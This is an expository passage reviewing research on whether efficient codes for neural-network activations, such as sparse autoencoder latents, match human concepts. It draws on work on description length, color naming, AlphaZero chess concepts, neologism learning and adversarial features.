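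Narrow dictionaries with many active latents gave long descriptions because the sender had to transmit many values. Their latents looked like small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, patterns spread over the whole image. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents also gave long descriptions, because specifying which latents were active took many bits. Those latents resembled whole digits copied from the dataset. Dictionaries of intermediate width and sparsity gave the shortest description, and their latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

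This result is encouraging because people also think of handwriting as made of strokes. But the researchers judged the latents by eye and did not measure label scores. The whole-digit latents are arguably easier to name than the strokes, since "a seven" is a common expression and a stroke might need a label like "diagonal line in the upper right". The strokes are more reusable, because a few of them combine into many digits. The shortest code consisted of describable parts, although a longer one had parts closer to concepts that already have names.

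The calculation also left out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which matter more when the dataset is small. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If each decoder weight also took 5 bits, every thousand latents would add about 65 bits per image. Counting these bits would favor narrower dictionaries, though it is unclear whether the minimum would move far enough to change the kind of latent found there.

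### Independent additivity

Ayonrinde and colleagues do not rely on compression alone to make an SAE understandable. They add a requirement called independent additivity, which says that a person can understand each latent without knowing the values of the others, and that the explanation of several latents together is the sum of their separate explanations:

$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

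Here $z_i$ is the contribution of latent *i* and $e$ is the explanation. Adding words usually means joining them into a phrase, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" make "the big blue bouncy ball".

The requirement exists because human memory is limited. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 312 million pairs and vastly more combinations of three or more. If the meaning of one latent depended on which others were active, no person could keep track of it, although a computer acting as the receiver could.

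A short code need not have this property. Suppose A and B are independent and each is present half the time. One sender transmits a bit for A and a bit for B. Another transmits a bit for whether A and B agree, and then a bit for B. Both codes take 2 bits and let the receiver recover A and B, so description length cannot distinguish them. In the second code, however, the agreement bit reveals nothing about A until the receiver also knows B. In larger cases, description length may favor the entangled code. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* acknowledges that powerful autoencoders with nonlinear decoders might compress activations further, but that their latents would probably be uninterpretable because they interact. Requiring independent additivity rules out such decoders. Because this restricts the set of permitted codes, the shortest one may become longer but cannot become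 shorter.

The requirement is also weaker than legibility. Ayonrinde and colleagues count any decoder that simply adds up dictionary vectors as satisfying it. They even count the 768 raw numbers of a GPT-2 activation, though elsewhere in the same paper they call such numbers entangled and uninterpretable. A person can't understand the activation by adding up what each number means, so an additive decoder doesn't guarantee that meanings add up along with the vectors. Labeling the latents would test whether they do, but the paper leaves out that step.

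*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Ayonrinde co-authored, makes the separation explicit. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues divide the complexity of an explanation into the bits that describe a model's parts and their connections, and the further complexity of relating those parts to human concepts. Restructuring a model into a shorter description improves the explanation only if it reduces the first by at least as much as it increases the second. They prove that this always holds if, under the chosen code, a model with a shorter description is never harder to interpret, but that condition builds legibility into the code. They accept that compression alone is insufficient, although they think it often yields interpretable results in practice.

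### Two concepts that occur together

Independent additivity also affects how Ayonrinde and colleagues count bits. If each latent has to make sense separately, they argue, the length of the whole message should be the sum of the lengths for the individual latents. For a latent that is either on or off, and on with probability *p*, an efficient code needs on average

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

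bits. This is the entropy of the latent, and it is highest, at 1 bit, when the latent is on half the time.

They apply this to an SAE that has to represent two concepts, A and B. It could have one latent for each, and activate both when both concepts are present. Or it could have three latents that are never active together, for A without B, B without A, and both. The two designs reconstruct the activations equally well. If A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, the costs are:

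| | Separate latents for A and B | Three exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| A and B independent (together on 1% of inputs) | 0.938 bits, L0 = 0.20 | 0.954 bits, L0 = 0.19 |
| A and B usually together (on 9% of inputs) | 0.938 bits, L0 = 0.20 | 0.598 bits, L0 = 0.11 |

L0 favors the three exclusive latents in both cases. This helps explain feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Some splitting is useful. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for mathematical terminology in a small dictionary was replaced by latents for topics such as category theory in larger ones. They also found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts, which added little understanding. Description length discourages splits that save too little. When A and B are independent, it favors the separate latents. With these probabilities, it switches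 to the exclusive latents once A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a quarter of the occurrences of each.

When two concepts usually occur together, the shortest code has an entry for the compound, whether or not the compound has a name. Suppose that in some corpus nearly all the German is in contracts and nearly all the contracts are in German. An efficient dictionary would have a latent for German contracts and two rarely used latents, one for other German text and one for contracts in other languages. People can describe all three, but they normally use the separate concepts "German" and "contract", which also work in texts where the two don't go together. If a dozen concepts regularly occurred together, the label for the compound would be a long list, but the compound could still be legible if people already had a name for it, as they do for "wedding" or "thunderstorm".

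The compound saves bits only because each latent is encoded independently and the lengths are added. A sender could instead keep the separate latents and make the code for B depend on A. When A is present, B is present 90% of the time, so the sender can use a short code for B's presence and a longer one for its absence. This reduces the description length of the separate latents from 0.938 to 0.595 bits, slightly less than the three exclusive latents need. Familiar concepts can therefore be just as efficient as compounds if the code uses the relations between them. Ayonrinde and colleagues adopted additive counting for the sake of human readers, but it overstates the compound's advantage.

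Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, found a similar pressure toward compounds when a dictionary is too small for all the concepts. They assume that activations are sums of perpendicular concept directions, each either present or absent. One example has three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents, which may both be active at once. If one latent represents B and the other C, the reconstruction always lacks A. If the SAE replaces the latent for B with one for A and B together, it reconstructs both concepts when they occur together but misses B when B occurs without A. This change lowers the error exactly when B occurs more often with A than without it.

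Mencattini and colleagues conclude that what matters is how often concepts occur together, not whether they are correlated. This is true of their inequality, but if A and B are independent, the inequality holds only when A is present on more than half of all inputs, which is unlikely for the rare concepts that SAEs are meant to find. Rare concepts that occur together often enough to satisfy the inequality will therefore also be correlated. Mencattini and colleagues also compare decompositions by L0, so their analysis leaves out the bits for dictionary size and for the latents' values.

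### Birds and other animals

Every bird is by definition an animal, and Ayonrinde and colleagues use this relation to show how a shorter code can follow human categories. A conventional SAE would tend to have one latent for birds and another for all other animals, because then at most one of them has to be active on any input. If *p*(A) is the probability of an animal and *p*(B) is the probability of a bird, this pair of latents has an L0 of *p*(A) and a description length of H(*p*(A) − *p*(B)) + H(*p*(B)).

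The alternative is a tree, in which the latent for birds can be active only if the latent for animals is. The sender first transmits whether there is an animal, and mentions birds only if there is one:

$$DL = H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_B/p_A)$$

If 20% of inputs contain an animal and half of those contain a bird, the tree takes 0.922 bits and the conventional SAE 0.938. The tree's description is always at least as short. Its L0 is higher, because both latents are active when there is a bird, so minimizing bits leads to the tree but minimizing L0 never would. The paper gives the tree's L0 as *p*(A) + *p*(B|A), but the latent for birds is active on a fraction *p*(B) of all inputs, so the correct value is *p*(A) + *p*(B), or 0.3 here.

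The shorter code replaces the awkward category "animals other than birds" with the ordinary category "animals". It also keeps independent additivity in a looser sense, because a person can understand each tree separately from the others. However, the tree code is shorter because one latent's code depends on another, and other dependencies would save just as much. A sender could first transmit whether there is a bird, and only if there isn't, whether there is some other animal. That message also takes 0.922 bits on average. Exploiting the relation between the two categories shortens the description, but both codes do this equally well. Choosing trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is active rules out the bird-first code, and that choice already resembles a human taxonomy.

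### Choosing decompositions by description length

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, carried out a much fuller version of the comparison on activations from DINOv3, a large image model. They wanted to know whether the units of a dictionary should be single directions, as in an SAE, or blocks of several directions that are active together. A block can represent a concept that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve. They estimate the bits per activation as

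$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D),$$

where the terms are the cost of specifying which *k* of the *G* blocks are active, of the values *z* inside those blocks, of the residual *r* that the blocks fail to reconstruct, and of the dictionary *D*, spread over *N* tokens. Every decomposition has to reach the same error δ, and pays for whatever detail it still lacks. This corrects both weaknesses of the GPT-2 comparison, the unequal accuracy and the free decoder.

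They based δ on what the activations are used for. When they rounded the activations more coarsely, image classification hardly suffered until the rounding had removed about 20% of the variance, while depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. With δ at 20%, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. One reason is that specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than specifying each active direction. If each block has three directions, picking 8 of 4,096 blocks takes 81 bits, while picking the same 24 directions individually out of 12,288 takes 247 bits.

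Fel and colleagues tried three designs and 288 configurations. They caution that the minima are shallow and that only the direction of the effect is reliable. For one design, the best block size ranged from one to three dimensions, and a one-dimensional block is an ordinary SAE latent. They also estimated the code lengths from the variances of the values rather than measuring them from actual messages.

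The results favor legibility, at least in the examples. In the image classifier Inception v1, ordinary SAEs have many latents for curves, each active over a narrow range of orientations. A single block covers curves of every orientation, so it can be labeled "curve" without a list of angles. In DINOv3, the best single block for detecting a class of objects usually outperformed the best single latent. However, no direction inside a block has a meaning of its own, because rotating the directions leaves the block unchanged. A person has to understand the block as a whole, and a three-dimensional block may need a map as well as a label. For instance, one block in DINOv3 covers a continuous range from leafy cabbage to cauliflower.

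Other researchers have built description length into training to avoid training many dictionaries and choosing among them. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for every dictionary entry used, on top of the usual penalties for error and for the size of the values. The paper interprets the three penalties as code lengths, although they are convenient substitutes for actual bit counts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply the same principle to the network's learned weights instead of its activations. They train components that add up to the original weights, keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible for any one input. In three kinds of toy network whose correct decomposition they knew in advance, the method recovered it with small errors.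 These networks compute simple functions of numbered inputs, so results from them cannot show whether the components of a real model would be legible.

*A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2025) proposes an autoencoder whose description length can be calculated rigorously, and makes the much bolder claim that its latents will automatically be explainable once that length reaches its minimum. The paper defines understanding as compression ("to understand is to compress"). By this definition, a machine that compresses well understands its data, but it doesn't follow that a person can understand the machine's latents. For example, the message about whether A and B agree was as short as any other but still hard to read.

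Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, made every latent either 0 or 1, which removes the *B* bits for its value. For the GPT-2 SAE, this would reduce the bound from 1,405 bits to 950. They used binary latents for legibility, since many latents make sense only when strongly active and a binary latent cannot be weakly active. They mainly tested transcoders on a small language model, SmolLM2-135M. Transcoders resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a network from that part's input. Making the latents binary raised the average label score but also increased the error.

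The binary versions also had more latents that were active extremely often, in one case on over half of all tokens, and these were mostly uninterpretable. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each latent was active, the ordinary latents did slightly better. They suspect that information once carried by weak responses had moved into the very frequent latents. Sending such latents does not take especially many bits, since even one active on half of all tokens needs only 1 bit per token. But the binary and ordinary versions differed in accuracy, so the experiment does not compare label scores at equal ε.

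Mencattini and colleagues compared pairs of published SAEs for Google's Gemma language models. In each pair, one SAE was more efficient, meaning that it was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other and better in at least one of the two. The more efficient SAE had the better automated label score in 89% of pairs of Top-k SAEs and in 99% of pairs of the older design with a sparsity penalty. They take this as a sign that label scores are unreliable, because under their theory an SAE should have to give up some sparsity or accuracy for each latent to stand for one concept. But the theory concerns the SAE with the purest latents possible at a given sparsity and accuracy, and these SAEs were not trained for purity. It could instead be that more efficient SAEs tend to be easier to label. The results are not yet evidence about description length, because a wider dictionary can improve both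 sparsity and accuracy while increasing the number of bits needed to identify each latent.

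## Whether efficient codes should match human concepts

Short codes for a network's activations sometimes consist of parts that people recognize, such as the pen strokes in handwritten digits. There is an argument that this is no coincidence:

1. The world contains regularities that recur in many different situations.
2. A network that predicts well has to encode these regularities.
3. Human vocabularies are efficient codes for the same regularities.
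4. Therefore, an efficient code for the network's activations will consist largely of concepts that people can name.

The conclusion also assumes that there is essentially only one efficient way to divide the regularities into concepts. Otherwise, a person and a network could both encode the same regularities efficiently and still share few concepts. For example, the code that transmitted one concept and whether it agreed with another was as short as the code that transmitted both directly.

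### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth defends the most general version of this argument, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he claims that for most systems, the information that matters far away has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. A container of gas holds an enormous number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but an engineer who wants to predict how the gas affects the rest of a machine needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth claims that such summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. In a slide presentation, he adds that something like this must often be true for science to work the way it does.

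If he is right, the missing assumption looks much more plausible, because the physical world determines which information has effects at a distance. A network trained to predict the machine would have little use for the positions of individual molecules, whatever the network's architecture.

The best objection is that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* makes this distinction and cites competing scientific schools as evidence that a phenomenon can have more than one workable theory. For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, for example, any two of temperature, pressure and volume determine the third. One physicist could track temperature and volume, another could track pressure and volume, and both would have the same information. The hypothesis may therefore determine what information an efficient code has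 to convey, but not how to divide that information into entries.

The commenter is still optimistic, arguing that an AI system could learn so many useful abstractions that the human ones would be among them. Researchers could then find familiar concepts in a network, but most entries in its shortest code might still be unfamiliar.

*Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. It formally proves several theorems about the description and criticizes the research program's progress so far. Such theorems can make the idea of a natural abstraction precise, but experiments are needed to determine whether people and networks converge on the same ones.

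### What a good predictor has to encode

The claim that a good predictor has to encode the world's regularities rests on a close link between prediction and compression. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) describes this link for the human brain. Because efficient codes use fewer bits for more probable things, the model that gives the shortest two-part code for some data is also the most probable model given the data. The same link holds for a language model, since its training loss is a code length. A network that misses a regularity needs extra bits wherever the regularity would have helped.

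However, this favors encoding only what helps the network with its own data. Language models process text as tokens, so they benefit from recognizing base64 strings that decode into plain text, a category most people never need. Image classifiers also use features that people cannot see.

A good predictor can also miss a simple regularity. Gładziejewski compares three models of the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each digit of the model and one for each error. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 + 2 = 10 bits, and copying out the string takes 16. He concludes that the principle selects the 10-bit model. But repeating 01101110 twice would reproduce the string exactly and take only 8 bits. Two learners that consider different candidate models can therefore end up with different codes for the same data.

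Language models do learn many human categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people judged how well items such as "robin" or "chair" fitted categories such as "bird" or "furniture". The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then took the vectors that more than 40 models use for these items and used k-means, which puts nearby vectors together, to sort each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups matched the human categories at about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer.

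This result supports the easiest grade of legibility, since the groups roughly follow categories that already have names. The match is weaker inside the categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was also closer than that for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". For most models that generate text, the rank correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15. It reached 0.38 for BERT, an older type of model that does not generate text. A latent labeled "bird" might therefore be active for the right animals but not most active for the ones people find most typical. A detection score would not show this difference, because it does not measure how strongly the latent responds.

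The agreement could also come from the training text rather than from natural abstractions. The models learned from text written by people, and human categories shape that text. Word2Vec and GloVe, much simpler methods that compute word vectors by tracking which words occur near each other, matched the human categories about as well as recent language models did. The models may have learned how people talk, rather than finding the same regularities in the world independently.

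### Color names as compression

The best evidence that human words are efficient codes comes from names for colors. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, analyzed the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named 330 color chips. They added similar data for American English. In their model, a speaker thinks of a color and says a word, and a listener works out which colors the speaker may have meant. An efficient language minimizes

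$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;Y),$$

where *M* is the meaning the speaker has in mind, *W* is the word and *Y* is the color itself. The left-hand term is the complexity of the language, the number of bits its words carry about the speaker's meaning. *I*(*W*;*Y*) is its accuracy, the number of bits a word gives the listener about the color. β sets how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth.

A language with a single color word has zero complexity and zero accuracy. If all 330 chips were equally common, a language with a separate word for each would have a complexity of log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits. Ten equally common words with sharp boundaries would have a complexity of only about 3.3 bits. For each value of β, some system of names best balances complexity and accuracy, and together these systems form a theoretical limit.

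Real languages were close to this limit. Zaslavsky and colleagues found an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older theory that measures complexity by the number of common color terms. The number of words is a poor substitute for the number of bits, just as L0 is for description length. The best artificial systems also resembled the real languages, with an average distance of 0.18, where 0 means identical. According to the team's companion paper, *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), small changes in β account for much of the variation between languages. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the account beyond color.

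These calculations start from human perception and needs. Zaslavsky and colleagues placed the colors in a space that reflects how well people can tell them apart. They used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to refer to each color, although they also tested the model on languages left out of that estimate. They found that color words are efficient given how people see color and which colors they need to talk about.

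Even under those conditions, efficiency does not single out human vocabularies. Randomly generated color naming systems, made of rounded regions of color space, are often closer to the theoretical limit than real languages are, so something else must explain why languages use the particular efficient systems they do. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) proposes that vocabularies become efficient and human-like when each generation learns them from the last and uses them to communicate. A network's latents are not passed between speakers, so an efficient code for activations may lack whatever structure this process gives to words.

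Artificial systems can nevertheless arrive at color categories similar to human ones. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a color-discrimination game. The networks developed naming systems that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. *Name Your Colour For the Task* (2022) reduced images to a few colors while preserving a network's ability to recognize objects, and the palettes developed in a pattern like that of basic color terms across languages. In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias* (2025), language models learned random color-naming systems from examples and passed them on over many rounds. The systems became more efficient and more like those of human languages.

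Chaabouni and colleagues found that the efficiency of the names in the color game depended crucially on the networks exchanging discrete symbols rather than continuous signals. Activations are continuous, so the pressure that produces word-like categories may be weak inside a network. A sparse autoencoder partly restores this pressure by describing each activation with a list of separate latents, so some of the resemblance between latents and words could come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

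### Cats, clusters and a biased comparison

Gładziejewski applies the idea of compression to ordinary objects. In a room with a cat, a pizza and a dusty cupboard, the cat's paws, torso and tail move together, so a model that treats them as one thing predicts many sensations efficiently. It is logically possible to treat the cat's whiskers, the pizza's crust and the dust as one object too, but nothing similar connects them. Gładziejewski concludes that common-sense objects are real patterns that the brain extracts from sensory data by trying to predict them.

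This supports the claim that everyday nouns follow regularities in the world. Any network that predicts video of the room would probably benefit from an entry for the cat. But the argument is theoretical and depends on a particular account of the brain. Gładziejewski also accepts Dennett's point that people choose among possible compressions according to their goals and limitations.

Shani and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about human efficiency. They scored the human categories and the groups that k-means had found with a formula that adds complexity and distortion:

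$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2$$

The complexity *I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits of information that an item's group *C* provides about the item's identity *X*. The distortion is the average squared distance between each item's vector $e_i$ and the center of its group, $\bar{e}_c$. With β set to 1, the k-means groups had a lower (better) score than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more nuance.

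The comparison was biased toward the models. K-means searches for the grouping with the lowest distortion, which is one of the score's two terms, and distortion is computed from the model's own vectors. For a given number of groups, human categories can never have lower distortion than the best k-means grouping, however well they serve people. They could score better only through lower complexity, for example by being more unequal in size. The choice of β, the weight on distortion, is also arbitrary, because doubling every vector would quadruple the distortion without changing the complexity.

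The experiment therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters of a model's vectors. To test whether people compress less efficiently, researchers would have to score human categories by how similar the items seem to people, as the color studies do. The result still weakens the argument that efficient codes will be nameable, because a method that describes a network's vectors efficiently does not arrive at exactly the human categories, even though the network learned from human text.

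### Different needs, different codes

A vocabulary is efficient only for particular needs and a particular range of situations. Suppose that half the mushrooms in a forest are red and half brown, and that half are poisonous. A painter and a forager may each use only two words for them. The painter's best words separate red from brown, and the forager's separate poisonous from edible. Both vocabularies take 1 bit per mushroom, and each makes exactly the distinction its user needs. If color is unrelated to poison, the forager learns nothing useful from the painter's words. If color correctly indicates poison 90% of the time, the painter's words provide about 0.53 of the 1 bit the forager needs.

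Which vocabulary is most efficient also depends on how often people need each distinction. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues estimated how often speakers of 130 languages need to refer to different colors, and found that demand for some regions of color space was up to 30 times greater than for others. An efficient language makes finer distinctions where demand is greater, so the best vocabulary can change with what people talk about.

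A code that is efficient for one task need not be efficient for another. A language model has to predict the next token, while people use words to coordinate, explain and plan. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the model's activations, so it benefits from describing anything that varies a lot, whether or not the variation affects the model's output or matters to a person.

This objection has less force for language models, because a vocabulary that serves many tasks has to be more general than the painter's or the forager's. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* distinguishes a word's usefulness in a particular task from its informativeness, which is how well it helps a listener understand the speaker whatever the task. Predicting text on every subject also favors general concepts, and the text reflects what people need to talk about. It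 is therefore reasonable to expect language models' concepts to overlap considerably with people's. By the same reasoning, there should be less overlap for networks that never learned from human data.

### Teaching new chess concepts

Vocabularies can also grow, so a concept without a name today may have one later. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* compares how speakers of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, named colors about four decades apart. Their naming system changed but stayed close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. If human vocabularies can move from one efficient system to another, people might also be able to learn a network's efficient concepts.

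The best test of this idea is an experiment with AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for concepts that strong human players did not have. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they looked for a direction in the activations, using as few neurons as possible, along which AlphaZero's chosen line of play scored higher at every step than the inferior lines it had rejected. They treated that direction as a candidate for the concept behind the plan.

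Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two steps:

- **Teachability.** For each candidate, they collected positions that exemplified it and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves there. They then tested whether this student had learned to choose its teacher's moves in new examples, and compared it with a student trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
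- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the activations that occur in AlphaZero's games, and then from those that occur in top human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This step removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

The four grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

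| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

All four grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines, although the smallest gain was one puzzle. The two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group solved the second set without studying the lines. The players' comments strengthen the case that they learned. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The detour leaves a weakness near the enemy king that later makes a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster missed the idea at first but called it clever after studying it. The same player solved none of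 the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterward.

Another concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material, apparently did not transfer. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles rejected the right move in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that players may need more examples of this concept.

The experiment suggests that some of AlphaZero's concepts meet the teachable grade of legibility for some of the best chess players in the world. The researchers taught the concepts by example and did not try to name them. Existing words could still partly describe the bishop concept, which was closely related to the familiar ideas of space and recapturing pieces. The grandmasters could also explain many of AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess language after seeing them.

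The fraction of AlphaZero's concepts that people could learn is much harder to estimate. Many of the 97.6% that failed the first filter were probably trivial or already known, rather than beyond human understanding. The students were earlier versions of AlphaZero, and the concepts they could learn may differ from those people can learn. The search also left out concepts that don't correspond to a single direction in the activations, and plans that depend on several concepts at once. The researchers chose directions that separated good lines of play from bad ones, and didn't test whether those directions shortened a description of the activations. The experiment shows that some unfamiliar concepts in a network can be taught, but it provides little evidence about the typical entry in an efficient code.

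### New words for machine concepts

In a position paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose extending the human vocabulary with new words for machine concepts. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks, and they reject the idea that the two will converge as models improve. They mention move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, and say that the general concept behind it is still not understood.

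They also explain why some new words succeed. A successful word has to be efficient, which rules out both a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, because it would almost never be useful, and a word that applies to everything, because it would convey nothing. The concept must also be just beyond what people already understand, so that they can learn it. Sparse autoencoder training does not favor latents that meet this second requirement.

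Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Researchers write prompts containing the word, pair them with answers that show the desired concept, and train only the vector that represents the word. In an early experiment, the model Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for extremely good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when it asked for the opposite. In response to the opposite request, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. This reflected Gemma's own scoring, in which refusals were often among the lowest-scoring answers.

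In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and deliberately wrong answers. They measured how far each new word moved a small Gemma model from its normal behavior toward the behavior in the training examples. On average, the words covered 92% of the distance. They then questioned the model about each word, had another model summarize its replies as a description, and put the description into the prompt in place of the word. These descriptions covered 83% on average. The single-word synonyms the model suggested most often covered only 25%.

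This is weaker evidence for the describable grade than it first appears. A paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as much as the new word, but the researchers had chosen human concepts in advance, and the reader was a language model. Some of the words that worked for the model would not have worked for a person. When the researchers asked for synonyms of a new word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma produced "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4.

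Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a problem for label scores when the reader is a language model. If two models share an association that people lack, a label could score well but mean little, or something different, to a person.

The researchers also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. This is closer to a true machine concept, since a person cannot tell from reading an answer what probability Gemini would assign it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. Anyone can use the word to request such answers, and can combine it with requests for short answers or for numbers. But only Gemma learned the concept, and a person who uses the word successfully may still not know what the answers have in common.

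## Latents that predict without a name, and labels without learned structure

Networks can rely on patterns that mean nothing to people, and some of the clearest early evidence of this came from image classifiers. Conversely, a latent sometimes has an accurate label but reflects nothing the network learned.

### Image patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. In one case, imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda led a classifier to label it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes exploit patterns that occur in ordinary images and help to predict what those images show. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the networks.

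"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*. With two classes, written *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is clearly above zero, meaning that the feature correlates with the class. It is robust if this average stays clearly above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Useful features that fail this condition are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it does not favor ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

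To isolate the non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues took an image of one class, such as a dog, and picked another class at random, such as cat. They changed the image just enough for a standard classifier to label it a cat, although it still looked like a dog to people, and added it to a new training set with the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabeled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. In another version, they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, such as always changing dogs to cats.

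| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed toward a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The last row is the most striking because a classifier that had learned from this set what dogs look like would label every ordinary dog a cat. Visible features may have contributed a little to the scores for random classes, but under the fixed rule they mostly led to wrong answers.

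These patterns also reduce the number of bits needed to send the labels. A CIFAR-10 label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If sender and receiver both have the images and a classifier that is right 63.3% of the time, correcting its guesses takes at most 2.11 bits per label. With enough images, the length of the classifier becomes negligible and the patterns pass Dennett's test. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

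Later work by Li, Wang and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), suggests that non-robust features are useful mainly for classification. They made versions of image sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden parts, and by removing noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, as a fraction of how well it performed when the network had trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four results was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

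A pattern that shortens a list of labels therefore may not help much to describe the images. The changes alter each pixel only slightly, so a code for the images could omit them and lose little accuracy. A code for a classifier's activations might not be able to omit them, because the classifier may amplify these faint patterns.

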